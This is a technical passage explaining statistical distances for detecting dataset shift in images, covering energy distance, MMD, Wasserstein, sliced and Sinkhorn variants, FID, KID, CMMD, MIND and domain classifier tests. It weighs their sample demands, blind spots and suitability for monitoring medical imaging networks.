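where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same. Otherwise, points from different distributions are further apart, on balance, than points from the same one. The three averages are all one must estimate. Colasanto, Focardi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels*, trace the idea to lectures that the statistician Gábor Székely gave in the mid-1980s, with Newton's gravitational energy as the model.

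Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distances with similarities. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, build it up in steps. Comparing the averages of x detects a change in the mean. Comparing the averages of both x and x² also detects a change in the variance. Adding further functions of x would detect subtler changes, and a kernel k(x, y) does the work of infinitely many such functions without computing any of them. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

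k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

With the Gaussian kernel it is zero only if P and Q are the same. If one uses −‖x − y‖ as the kernel instead, the formula becomes the squared energy distance. For samples x₁, …, x_n and y₁, …, y_m, the unbiased estimator is

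Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) / [n(n−1)] + Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) / [m(m−1)] − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j) / (nm)

The first two sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate up. Without those terms, the estimate averages zero when the distributions are equal, so it is sometimes negative.

The eight tumour probabilities from the permutation test show how these estimates work. The reference values were 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, and the target values were 40, 60, 70 and 80. Pairing them in order gives gaps of 30, 40, 40 and 30, so the Wasserstein distance between the samples is 35 points. The average distance is 36.25 points between the sets and 21.67 within each, so the squared energy distance is about 29. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.75, because three of the four reference values but none of the target values are at or below 30 percent. Because no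 value appears in both lists, estimates based on how often each value occurs would give a total variation of 1 and an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though the permutation test did not find a significant difference between the samples at the 0.05 level.

### Two distributions that do not overlap

Even with perfect knowledge of P and Q, the distances behave differently from one another once the distributions separate. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Q be P shifted right by a. At a = 0.5 they half overlap, and from a = 1 onwards they don't overlap. The MMD column uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1.

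| Offset | KL | JS | TV | Hellinger | KS | Wasserstein | Squared energy distance | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 3 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5.33 | 1.81 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 19.33 | 1.85 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite throughout, because P always assigns probability to some region where Q assigns none. Jensen–Shannon, total variation, Hellinger and Kolmogorov–Smirnov reach their maxima at an offset of 1 and stay there, so each has the same value at an offset of 10 as at an offset of 1.

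The Wasserstein distance always equals the offset a, since every point has to move by a. The squared energy distance is 2a − 2/3 once the distributions separate, so it also keeps growing. MMD grows while the gap is comparable to the kernel bandwidth, then levels off because the kernel is nearly zero for all distant pairs.

This matters for images because they fill only a thin part of pixel space. Almost every random combination of pixel values is noise, whereas neighbouring pixels in a real photograph or scan are strongly related. The 64 by 64 particle detector images in *Score-based Diffusion Models for Generating Liquid Argon Time Projection Chamber Images* (Imani, Wongjirad and Aeron, 2023) are an extreme case. They are mostly blank, so they probably vary in far fewer ways than 4,096 pixels would allow.

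Distributions concentrated on thin sets can easily fail to overlap, even when the difference between them is small. Suppose one scanner stores grey images in which the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal, and another does the same but adds one grey level to each red value. No image from one scanner could have come from the other, so the total variation distance is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, just as they would be if the second scanner produced only static. The Wasserstein distance reflects the actual change of one grey level in the red value of each pixel.

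### Why the estimates need so many images

A histogram, the obvious way to estimate a density, divides the space into cells and counts the images in each, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten bins are enough for the brightness of an image. With ten bins per value, two values need 100 cells and ten values need ten billion. Even with only two bins per value, "dark" and "bright", a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^3,072 possible cells, a number with 925 digits. Nearly every occupied cell would hold a single image, so reference and target images would almost never share a cell, and the estimated total variation would be about 1 even for two samples from the same hospital.

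A smoothed histogram has the same problem, because the estimate still needs enough images near every point. Kansal and colleagues say that, for this reason, Kullback–Leibler and related divergences are intractable to estimate in high dimension.

The Wasserstein distance needs no densities, but high dimension makes it slow to estimate too. A sample of n points leaves gaps, and in many dimensions the gaps close very slowly as n grows. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, recount a result by the mathematician Richard Dudley from the late 1960s. For a distribution with a density in d dimensions, where d is above 2, the average Wasserstein distance between the distribution and a sample from it shrinks in proportion to

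n^(−1/d)

Halving this error therefore takes 2^d times as much data. That is manageable in two or three dimensions, but the factor is about 4.3 billion at d = 32 and far too large to be practical at d = 3,072.

The error also starts out large. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random images would then be about 78 apart, and in two samples of 1,000 nearly every pair would be more than 74 apart. Even with the best pairing, the estimated Wasserstein distance between two samples from the same distribution would be over 70, although the true distance is zero. Shifting one pixel value by one standard deviation produces a true distance of only 1. A permutation test accounts for the baseline of 70, because shuffled samples are just as far apart, but the shift would still change the estimate only slightly and so be hard to detect.

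The error can shrink faster for real images, because their pixel values are not independent. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, rather than on the number of pixels. Images only need to lie near a low-dimensional set. Suppose the space is scaled so that its diameter is at most 1, and every image lies within a distance ε of a suitably regular set of dimension s, where s is above 2. The error then shrinks at the faster rate n^(−1/s) until n reaches about (3ε)^(−s). With s = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is more than 10^15 images, so the slow rate would never matter in practice.

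The error bound is better still when the data form a few tight clusters. For m small clusters and n samples, Weed and Bach prove a bound proportional to √(m/n), which also holds only up to some sample size.

These results show that estimating the Wasserstein distance takes fewer images than the pixel count would suggest, but at an intrinsic dimension of 10, halving the error still takes 1,024 times as much data. A hospital also can't easily check the intrinsic dimension of its images.

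### Why kernel and energy tests lose power

MMD and the energy distance seem to avoid these problems because they are built from averages, and the error of an average shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Colasanto and colleagues count this as a decisive advantage over the Wasserstein distance. Tests based on MMD and the energy distance also do well in practice in low dimension. In a comparison of well over a dozen tests on a range of simulated shifts, *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) found that MMD had the highest mean detection rate, 90 percent in two dimensions and 82 percent in five, while a multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached 54 percent in both.

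But Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that a small estimation error doesn't guarantee a powerful test. As the dimension d grows, the error may stay the same while the quantity to detect shrinks towards zero.

Whether a test's power falls in a simulation as the number of dimensions d grows depends on how the researcher extends the shift to the new dimensions. Suppose P is a normal distribution centred at the origin, and Q is the same distribution with its first coordinate shifted by 1. The researcher could leave each added coordinate unshifted or shift it by 1 too. Shifting it adds evidence with every dimension, and in earlier simulations of this kind power barely fell. Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays constant as d grows, because this divergence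 limits how well any test can do. Shifting only the first coordinate keeps the divergence constant, while shifting all of them multiplies it by d.

They then simulated three fair comparisons: normal distributions with different means, Laplace distributions (which have heavier tails) with different means, and normal distributions that differed in the variance of one coordinate. The power of the MMD test fell with dimension in all three, at every bandwidth they tried. For normal distributions with unit variance and means a distance δ apart, a bandwidth of √d gives

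MMD² ≈ δ² / [e(d + 2)]

When δ is 1, this is about 0.03 in ten dimensions and 0.00012 in 3,072. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is ½ in both cases.

The median heuristic, a common rule that sets σ to the median distance between points, also gives a bandwidth of about √d. For the normal distributions, this was the best choice available. A much smaller bandwidth makes MMD shrink exponentially with dimension. This happened for the Laplace distributions, where the median heuristic gave too small a bandwidth, so no simple rule for the bandwidth is safe.

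This happens because distances between pairs of points vary little relative to their average in high dimension. If the coordinates are independent standard normal values, the distance between two points in one dimension averages 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In 3,072 dimensions it averages 78, with a standard deviation of 1. Shifting one coordinate of the target distribution by 1 lengthens the typical distance between a reference point and a target point by only 0.006, and the other 3,071 coordinates add noise that obscures this change.

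By a rough calculation, a test on the shifted coordinate alone would need about 8 images in each set for an even chance of detection at the 0.05 level. An MMD test with a large bandwidth, applied to all 3,072 values, would need about 260. The number for the MMD test grows with the square root of d, so quadrupling the number of pixels would double it. This growth is far slower than for the Wasserstein distance, and a team with thousands of images would have enough for the MMD test.

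Subtler shifts are much harder to detect. When all distances are nearly equal, the kernel is almost linear in squared distance over the range that occurs, so MMD is mostly sensitive to differences in the mean and in the total variance. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) tested kernels of the energy-distance type on two distributions that occupy alternate corners of a cube, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both, so their means are also the same. By dimension 16, with 100 points per sample, no kernel in the family detected the difference. Each distribution then covers 32,768 corners, so the samples include only a tiny fraction of them.

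A related test, which uses distances to check whether two lists of measurements depend on each other, fails in a similar way. According to *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019), the test has trivial power in high dimension when the dependence is nonlinear and the individual components are uncorrelated.

### Testing each pixel separately

A team could avoid high-dimensional distances by running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each pixel value. With 3,072 tests and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each p-value is 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016. A permutation test needs more than 61,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

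With large samples, though, the correction reduces sensitivity less than one might expect from the tiny threshold. With 1,000 images in each set, a single test is significant at the 0.05 level when the largest gap between the cumulative shares is at least about 6 percentage points. At the corrected level, the gap must be at least about 11 points. Detecting a 6-point gap at that level would take roughly three times as many images.

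The more serious weakness is that tests on single pixels don't measure how pixels vary together. In the chessboard example, every coordinate has the same distribution in both sets, so these tests couldn't detect the difference with any number of images. A sharper lens, a new texture or a lesion that appears in varying places can greatly change the relations between neighbouring pixels while hardly changing each pixel's distribution.

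### Why pixel distance is a poor yardstick

Wasserstein distance, energy distance and MMD with a Gaussian kernel all start from a ground metric, the distance ‖x − y‖ between two individual images. For raw images this is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If the ground metric is a bad measure of how different two images are, more data will not correct the statistical distances built on it.

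Suppose a dark scan has one white lesion six pixels wide and six pixels high, where dark is 0 and white is 1. Erasing the lesion changes 36 pixels, so the Euclidean distance from the original scan is √36 = 6. Moving the lesion four pixels to the right turns 24 pixels dark and 24 white, so the distance is √48 ≈ 6.9. The scan with the shifted lesion is therefore farther from the original than the scan with no lesion.

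The problem is worse for images with fine texture. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel flips every pixel. For a 32 by 32 image, the distance is then 32, the largest possible, although most people would not notice the difference.

The same thing happens with whole collections of images. If radiographers at a new hospital position patients a few pixels further to the left, the distance between the two hospitals' images may rise more than it would if a disease disappeared. The optimal transport plan will pair images by brightness and position rather than by diagnosis. Bischoff and colleagues note that images of white dogs and black dogs are far apart in pixel space, even though both show dogs. Kansal and colleagues say that comparing images directly in pixel space is neither practical nor meaningful.

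Pixel distance is a poor guide to changes in what images show, but it can still be useful in safety work for checking how a device records them. For example, a change of scanner is partly a change in noise, sharpness and colour, which pixels record directly.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

One remedy keeps the pixels but compares them along one line at a time. The sliced Wasserstein distance picks a random direction θ in pixel space, turns each image into a single number by projecting it onto that direction, and computes the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the two lists. It then averages over many directions:

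SW₂²(P, Q) = average over θ of W₂²(θᵀX, θᵀY)

Each direction requires only a projection and a sort, so computing time grows as n log n, compared with n³ for pairing the images exactly in the full space with the standard method. The sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2). Bischoff and colleagues found that 100 random directions were enough for a stable value even in 1,000 dimensions.

The method also works with other one-dimensional statistics, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to validating AI in physics, contrasts sliced tests with MMD, which it describes as sensitive to correlations and all higher-order structure. This contrast holds when the sliced test uses a limited number of directions. But the projections in all directions determine a distribution completely, so in principle the sliced Wasserstein distance is also zero only if P and Q are the same.

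SW₂ can be stable without being useful, because a random direction mixes all d coordinates and so dilutes a difference that lies along only a few of them. In general, SW₂ is at most W₂/√d. If one coordinate out of 1,000 shifts by one standard deviation, W₂ is 1 but SW₂ is only about 0.03. Adding more random directions would not help, because the average over all directions is small.

Bischoff and colleagues ran this experiment with 10,000 samples per set and between 5 and 1,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, only a trained domain classifier consistently separated the shifted samples from the originals. The sliced distance and MMD did not do so reliably, though MMD was at a disadvantage because they kept its bandwidth fixed. The sliced distance did much better when they shifted every coordinate.

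Two sets of images rarely differ along random directions, so it makes sense to choose directions suited to images. *MSW* (Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed bank of small filters instead of random directions. Each filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and responds to a pattern such as a stripe of a particular width and orientation. The 24 patterns and three colour axes give 72 filters, which the method also applies to smaller and smaller copies of each image. It applies each filter at every position in every image, then compares the responses from the two sets with a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance. Since each image contributes thousands of responses, the method can work with very few images.

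An experiment compared the fixed-filter distance with an earlier sliced distance that uses random filters, on ten artificial changes including noise, blur and faint patterns. With 500 images per set, the fixed-filter distance detected each of the ten changes in at least 80 percent of trials at one or more of the tested strengths. The random-filter distance reached that rate for four of them. On photographs of faces, the fixed-filter distance detected noise with a standard deviation of an eighth of a grey level, and it needed only 8 images per set when the noise was five times stronger.

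Haouchat and colleagues also checked whether the size of their distance was right. The true Wasserstein distance between two sets of images is rarely known, so they used a type of denoising filter for which the optimal transport plan provably pairs each photograph with its own denoised copy. The true W₂ is then the root mean square change per image. Their distance increased along with the true W₂, both when they removed detail and when they added it. With detail in colour, the distance based on random filters grew to twice the true value.

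Such sensitivity has a drawback for monitoring a network, because many classifiers would be unaffected by noise of an eighth of a grey level, and alarms would often be raised by harmless changes. The method also pools responses from all positions, which makes it robust to small movements but means it doesn't show where in the image something has changed. Smooth shading across a photograph, the only one of the ten changes that affects just coarse structure, was easier to detect with MMD on features from a pretrained network than with this method.

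### Sinkhorn divergence

Sinkhorn divergence keeps the full space and makes the transport problem easier instead. The best Wasserstein plan sends each image to one exact partner, and that partner can change completely when the sample changes slightly. Entropic regularisation adds a penalty for plans that are too precise:

OT_ε(P, Q) = min over γ of { E_γ ‖X − Y‖ + ε KL(γ ‖ P ⊗ Q) }

P ⊗ Q is the plan that pairs images entirely at random, and ε sets how strongly the minimum favours plans close to it. The penalty has a side effect: OT_ε is generally above zero even when P and Q are the same. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting the cost of moving each distribution onto itself:

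S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q)

A simple algorithm finds the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of an n by n table. Each pass takes about n² steps, and a smaller ε requires more passes. With 10,000 images per set, the table has 100 million entries.

As ε approaches zero, the divergence approaches the Wasserstein distance. As ε grows without limit, it approaches half the squared energy distance. For the two uniform distributions with an offset a of at least 1, those limits are a and a − 1/3, so the choice of ε hardly matters on a line, but it matters a lot in high dimension. For any fixed ε the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2), but its constant can grow like ε^(−d/2) as ε gets smaller. A small ε therefore requires many samples, as the Wasserstein distance does, while a large ε makes the test lose power, as the energy test does. Changing ε does not change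 the ground metric, so moving a lesion four pixels to the right still puts an image farther from the original than removing the lesion does.

The table summarises the options for two samples of n images, each with d pixel values. Computing requirements omit factors that depend only on d, except where d multiplies the number of tests.

| Distance | Needs overlap? | Sample demand | Computing cost | Usable on raw pixels? |
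|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | Yes, otherwise infinite | Exponential in d with histograms | Exponential in d with a full grid of cells | No |
| Jensen–Shannon, total variation, Hellinger | Yes, otherwise stuck at the maximum | Exponential in d with histograms | Exponential in d with a full grid of cells | No |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Yes, otherwise stuck at 1 | Low for one value; about three times higher for 3,072 | n log n per pixel value | Only one value at a time, so it misses joint changes |
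| Wasserstein | No | Error shrinks as n^(−1/d), or faster if intrinsic dimension is low | About n³ for exact pairing | Poorly |
| Energy distance | No | Error shrinks as n^(−1/2), but power falls with d | n² | For large or widespread shifts |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | No, but levels off beyond the bandwidth | Error shrinks as n^(−1/2), but power falls with d | n² | For large or widespread shifts, with a suitable bandwidth |
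| Sliced Wasserstein | No | Error shrinks as n^(−1/2), but random directions dilute local shifts | n log n per direction | Yes for noise, blur and colour, with filters made for images |
| Sinkhorn divergence | No | Between energy distance and Wasserstein, depending on ε | n² per pass | For large or widespread shifts, with a large ε |

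## Comparing images through learned features

Teams usually avoid the problems of pixel distance by comparing features instead of pixels. They pass both sets of images through an encoder and measure the distance between the two sets of features. If the encoder gives nearly the same features to a scan and to a copy shifted by four pixels, the shift no longer counts as a bigger change than erasing a lesion.

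The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert both sets of images to the size and format the encoder expects, using the same software for both.
2. Run every image through the encoder, with its weights fixed, to get a list of perhaps 2,048 features.
3. If there are too many features for the number of images, reduce them further. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the features vary most and keeps only those, for example the first 128.
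4. Compute a statistical distance between the two sets of features, or run a two-sample test on them.

If the encoder ignores a change, no distance computed on its features can detect it, however many images the team has. For example, an encoder that first turns every image grey would give identical features for two scanners that differ only in tint. PCA can lose more information because it drops directions along which the features of ordinary images hardly vary, and a rare abnormality may move the features in one of those directions. Bischoff and colleagues make the general point that two sets of images can have the same distribution of features even when the images themselves are distributed differently.

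### The Fréchet inception distance

The best-known distance of this kind is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to judge image generators. The encoder is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. FID uses the 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer, as *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes. It fits a normal distribution to each set of features and takes the squared Wasserstein distance W₂² between the two fits, which has an exact formula:

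FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the average features of the two sets. The covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q hold the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)²

If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

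FID depends only on means and covariances, so it can miss any other difference. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set, while in the target set half the values are −1 and half are +1. The target values also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so FID is zero, even though the true W₂ is about 0.64.

Real features are not normally distributed either. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) ran three standard tests of normality on the Inception features of 30,000 photographs, and all three overwhelmingly rejected it. They had expected this, because a network that separates 1,000 classes should produce features in many clusters. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) exploited this weakness by adjusting 512 images of random noise until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set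 of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was lower than that of 512 real photographs held out from the reference set (24.7 versus 58.6).

The figure of 58.6 for real photographs also shows that FID is biased in small samples. When two distributions are identical, the true FID is zero and the formula can't go below that, so sampling error can only push the estimate up. The sampling error is large because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated matrix is also rank-deficient, which means it shows no variation along some directions.

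When Chen compared real photographs with others from the same collection, FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 2.0 with 25,000. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) compared random subsets of ImageNet with the full collection of 1.2 million images and reported an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 images and 0.85 for 50,000. A hospital that checked 2,000 images one month and 1,000 the next would probably see FID rise even if nothing else had changed.

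Equal sample sizes don't remove the bias completely, because it also depends on how varied the images are. In one test by Bischoff and colleagues, FID was higher between two sets of non-dog photographs than between dogs and non-dogs, probably because the non-dog sets were more varied, which made the bias larger. A permutation test deals with much of this problem, as it does for the Wasserstein distance.

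FID is also sensitive to how software prepares the images. Parmar and colleagues, cited by Jayasumana and colleagues, found that resizing and compression could change FID considerably. For example, if a program halves an image of black and white stripes one pixel wide, like those in the previous section, the result is solid black or solid white if the program keeps every second pixel, but grey if it averages neighbouring pixels.

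This sensitivity is a fault if only the team's comparison software treats the two sets differently, because the resulting difference is an artefact. But if a hospital compresses its images before the diagnostic network receives them, the compression is part of the domain mismatch and the distance should include it.

Finally, the features reflect what helped Inception-v3 tell ImageNet classes apart. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of an image influenced FID most. These were mostly outside the face in portraits and usually a single object in bedroom images.

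Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024), in *F?D*, tested this with pairs of artificial faces that differed in one attribute, such as skin tone or the presence of a hat. They varied how common the attribute was in each set. With Inception features, the distance changed most for hats and barely changed for wrinkles or frowns. In a related test on real photographs, it also barely changed when they blurred everyone's eyes. ImageNet has classes for hats but none for tumours, so a hospital has little reason to expect these features to capture a change in its patients' lesions.

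### Proposed replacements

Researchers have proposed changing the distance, the encoder or both. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, kept Inception but replaced the Fréchet distance with squared MMD, and called the result the kernel inception distance (KID). *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025), which uses KID on microscope images, gives the kernel as

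k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³

where d is the number of features. KID uses the unbiased estimator of squared MMD, so it avoids FID's small-sample bias. It also makes no assumption of normality. However, cubing the bracket only produces products of up to three features, so KID can't detect differences that appear only in higher moments. In the example with values of −1 and +1, the third moments are zero in both sets, and KID is zero just as FID is. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) warns that artificial cell images can get a good KID while missing rare types of cell.

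Jayasumana's team changed both parts. Their distance, CMMD, is the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel on features from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. This kernel makes the MMD sensitive to differences in every moment. With a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is about 0.04 in the −1 and +1 example.

In 92.5 percent of comparisons across 1,633 prompts, human raters preferred images from a full generator to those from a version stopped early. The full generator also had the better CMMD score, but the version stopped early had better FID and KID scores. Since KID doesn't assume normality, its failure suggests that the Inception features were at least partly responsible. Jayasumana and colleagues also found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to give stable estimates, while CMMD was consistent with far fewer.

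Stein and colleagues concentrated on the encoder. They asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from the output of 41 generators. With Inception features, no common metric agreed strongly with these judgements except on one simple collection of tiny images. The Fréchet distance agreed much better with them when it used DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. For any given encoder, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators almost identically. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of distance with the tens of thousands of images they used per generator.

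The Monge inception distance (MIND), from Berthet and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps the Inception features and uses the sliced Wasserstein distance:

MIND = 3d × SW₂²(P, Q)

P and Q are now distributions of features, not pixels. The factor 3d only brings the values close to those of FID and doesn't affect how well MIND detects a difference. With 5,000 images per set, MIND reliably separated generated images from real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better than FID at ranking sets of images by strength of blur, and at ranking mixtures by how much of a general collection, from 1 to 10 percent, had been replaced by photographs of faces. MMD did as well as MIND on these tasks with 5,000 images or more.

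Matching the mean and covariance doesn't make MIND zero, but MIND can still be manipulated. When Berthet's team altered images to match these two statistics, FID fell to 11 percent of its original value, MMD to 12 percent and MIND to 31 percent.

### From judging generators to checking datasets

All these distances came from attempts to rank image generators, usually with the aim of matching people's judgments about which images look real. A dataset check instead tests whether a network is receiving data unlike its reference set. People may overlook faint sensor noise that confuses a classifier, or notice a tint that the classifier ignores. Agreement with human raters is therefore weak evidence that a distance is suitable for checking a hospital's data.

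FID is still biased in small samples, and KID still ignores higher moments, when the target images come from a scanner rather than a generator. The noise images matter less, because no hospital adjusts its scans to match the mean and covariance of a reference set. But developers can cause a similar problem by training a network to make features from two domains look alike, as in the satellite experiment by Cai and colleagues.

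The biggest practical difference is sample size, since a generator can produce 50,000 images on demand, while a clinic may have 200. Chen tested several distances at that smaller size, using Inception features of small photographs, reduced to 128 numbers with PCA. For each distance, Chen used a permutation test to check whether 200 altered examples differed from 200 unaltered ones. The table gives detection rates in percent at the 0.05 level. It includes the domain classifier test, which the next part explains, and Chen's own method, ZID, which combines six statistics based on nearest neighbours and Gaussian kernels.

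| Change in the target features | FID | KID | MIND | Domain classifier | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread around the mean shrinks by 5% | 8 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 97 |
| Random noise added | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 68 |
| Mean shifts along the main direction of variation | 67 | 97 | 93 | 11 | 91 |
| Two of ten classes missing | 93 | 88 | 83 | 15 | 85 |

FID did surprisingly well when classes were missing, given its poor reputation with small samples. Reducing the features to 128 left far fewer covariances to estimate, and the permutation test corrected for the bias. Inception's focus on object classes probably helped too. But FID, KID and MIND almost always missed small changes in spread. ZID was the only method in the table that detected each of the four changes more than half the time. Chen designed it to respond to many kinds of change, so tests by other researchers would be useful.

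A hospital also can't tell from a single distance whether its new images contain something unfamiliar or lack something that was in the reference set. Vashist and colleagues propose measuring the two separately. One number is based on the distance from each new image to its nearest reference image, and it rises when the new images contain unfamiliar content. The other is based on the distance from each reference image to its nearest new image, and it rises when content is missing. The distinction is useful for safety because unfamiliar images may cause errors that validation never measured, whereas missing ones mainly change how much each familiar kind of image should count in the average error.

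Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, divide FID among directions in feature space to find out how two sets of images differ. When they compared generated images with everyday photographs, one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24 percent of the distance. They used CLIP to match directions with text descriptions, and this direction mostly ran from cluttered scenes to simple ones with a single subject. A hospital could use the same calculation to separate a change in brightness from a change in anatomy, but it would need a list of medical concepts and an encoder that represents them.

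### Training a classifier to find the difference

The distances so far use an encoder trained for another purpose. A domain classifier test, or C2ST, instead trains a network to find whatever distinguishes the two sets. The team labels every reference image 0 and every target image 1, holds out some of each, and trains a classifier on the rest to predict the label. If the sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on the held-out images should be close to 50 percent. Lopez-Paz and Oquab helped popularize the method in 2017.

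Suppose the classifier is right on 60 percent of 200 held-out images, half of them from each set. Under the null hypothesis, its accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The observed accuracy is therefore 0.10 / 0.035, or about 2.8, standard deviations above chance. The p-value is about 0.002, so the test detects a shift. With only 50 held-out images, the same accuracy would be 1.4 standard deviations above chance and the p-value would be about 0.08.

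Accuracy also measures distance. It can't exceed ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance, so a true accuracy of 60 percent means that TV is at least 0.2. TV could be much larger, because a better classifier might find more differences.

An accuracy near 50 percent can simply mean that the classifier is poor. Bischoff and colleagues constructed two distributions that an ideal classifier could tell apart with 65 percent accuracy. Their trained classifier reached only about 50 percent when it had too few examples or too small a network. Chen's results in the table may have a similar cause, since Chen used a small network and had to divide the 200 images in each set between training and evaluation.

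With plenty of data, the opposite problem appears, because tiny differences in many features can add up to almost perfect separation. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and each feature's mean is a quarter of a standard deviation higher in the target set. The best possible accuracy is 55 percent with one feature, 89 percent with 100 and over 99.9 percent with 1,000. Once accuracy is close to 100 percent, it can't show whether a shift is getting worse.

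Bischoff's team found that one generator's chest X-rays were close to real ones by sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD and Fréchet distance, but a domain classifier still separated the two sets well. Real X-rays often have text near the top, such as a patient number or the date. A classifier trained to distinguish two hospitals' X-rays could reach high accuracy by using such text, even if the diagnostic network ignores it. Inspecting the images that the classifier identifies most confidently can show whether it relies on the text.

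### Learning a kernel for MMD

Deep kernels bring a similar kind of training to MMD. An ordinary Gaussian kernel on fixed features gives every feature the same importance, including those that are irrelevant to the shift. Liu, Xu and colleagues proposed a kernel in 2020 that contains a trainable network φ:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Both κ and q are Gaussian kernels, with κ comparing the learned features and q comparing the images themselves. The small number ε lets the kernel still detect, in principle, a difference that φ ignores.

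The team trains φ on part of the data to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, because a higher ratio means a higher detection rate when samples are large. It then runs a permutation test on the remaining data. Bischoff and colleagues note that the domain classifier test amounts to MMD with a kernel based on the classifier. A deep kernel is more flexible and need not reduce every image to a guess of "reference" or "target".

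A team using either method has to retrain it for every new target set. A classifier that has learned to detect images from March's new scanner may be useless for detecting April's blurred images. The team also has to reserve some of the images for training, which is a problem when there are few of them. The results are hard to compare over time, since a rise in accuracy from 65 to 70 percent could mean that the shift has grown or that training went better.

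### What each kind of encoder ignores

The network being assessed is a natural choice of encoder. Any change in the images that affects its outputs must also affect the features in its earlier layers, so comparing those features concentrates on what the network uses. The reference images should be ones the network hasn't trained on, because it may produce unusually distinct features for images it has memorised.

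Such a comparison can't detect differences that the network's features don't capture. In the X-ray example, the network treated faint lesions as healthy tissue. If its last layer produces the same features for both, comparing those features won't reveal a rise in faint lesions, even as the network misses more patients. Layers closer to the input discard less information, but they also contain more harmless variation.

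Kabra and Balakrishnan's results show that the learned features depend strongly on the training task. A network trained to classify people's race, age and gender reacted strongly to hair length, probably because hair length correlates with perceived gender. It hardly reacted to blurred eyes or mouths. A network trained to recognise individual people reacted to both kinds of blur and less to hair length.

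An encoder trained on ImageNet labels misses some differences between images, and which ones it misses depends on the ImageNet classes. A newer design and more classes may not help much. Stein and colleagues tested a modern network trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and it focused as narrowly on objects as Inception does.

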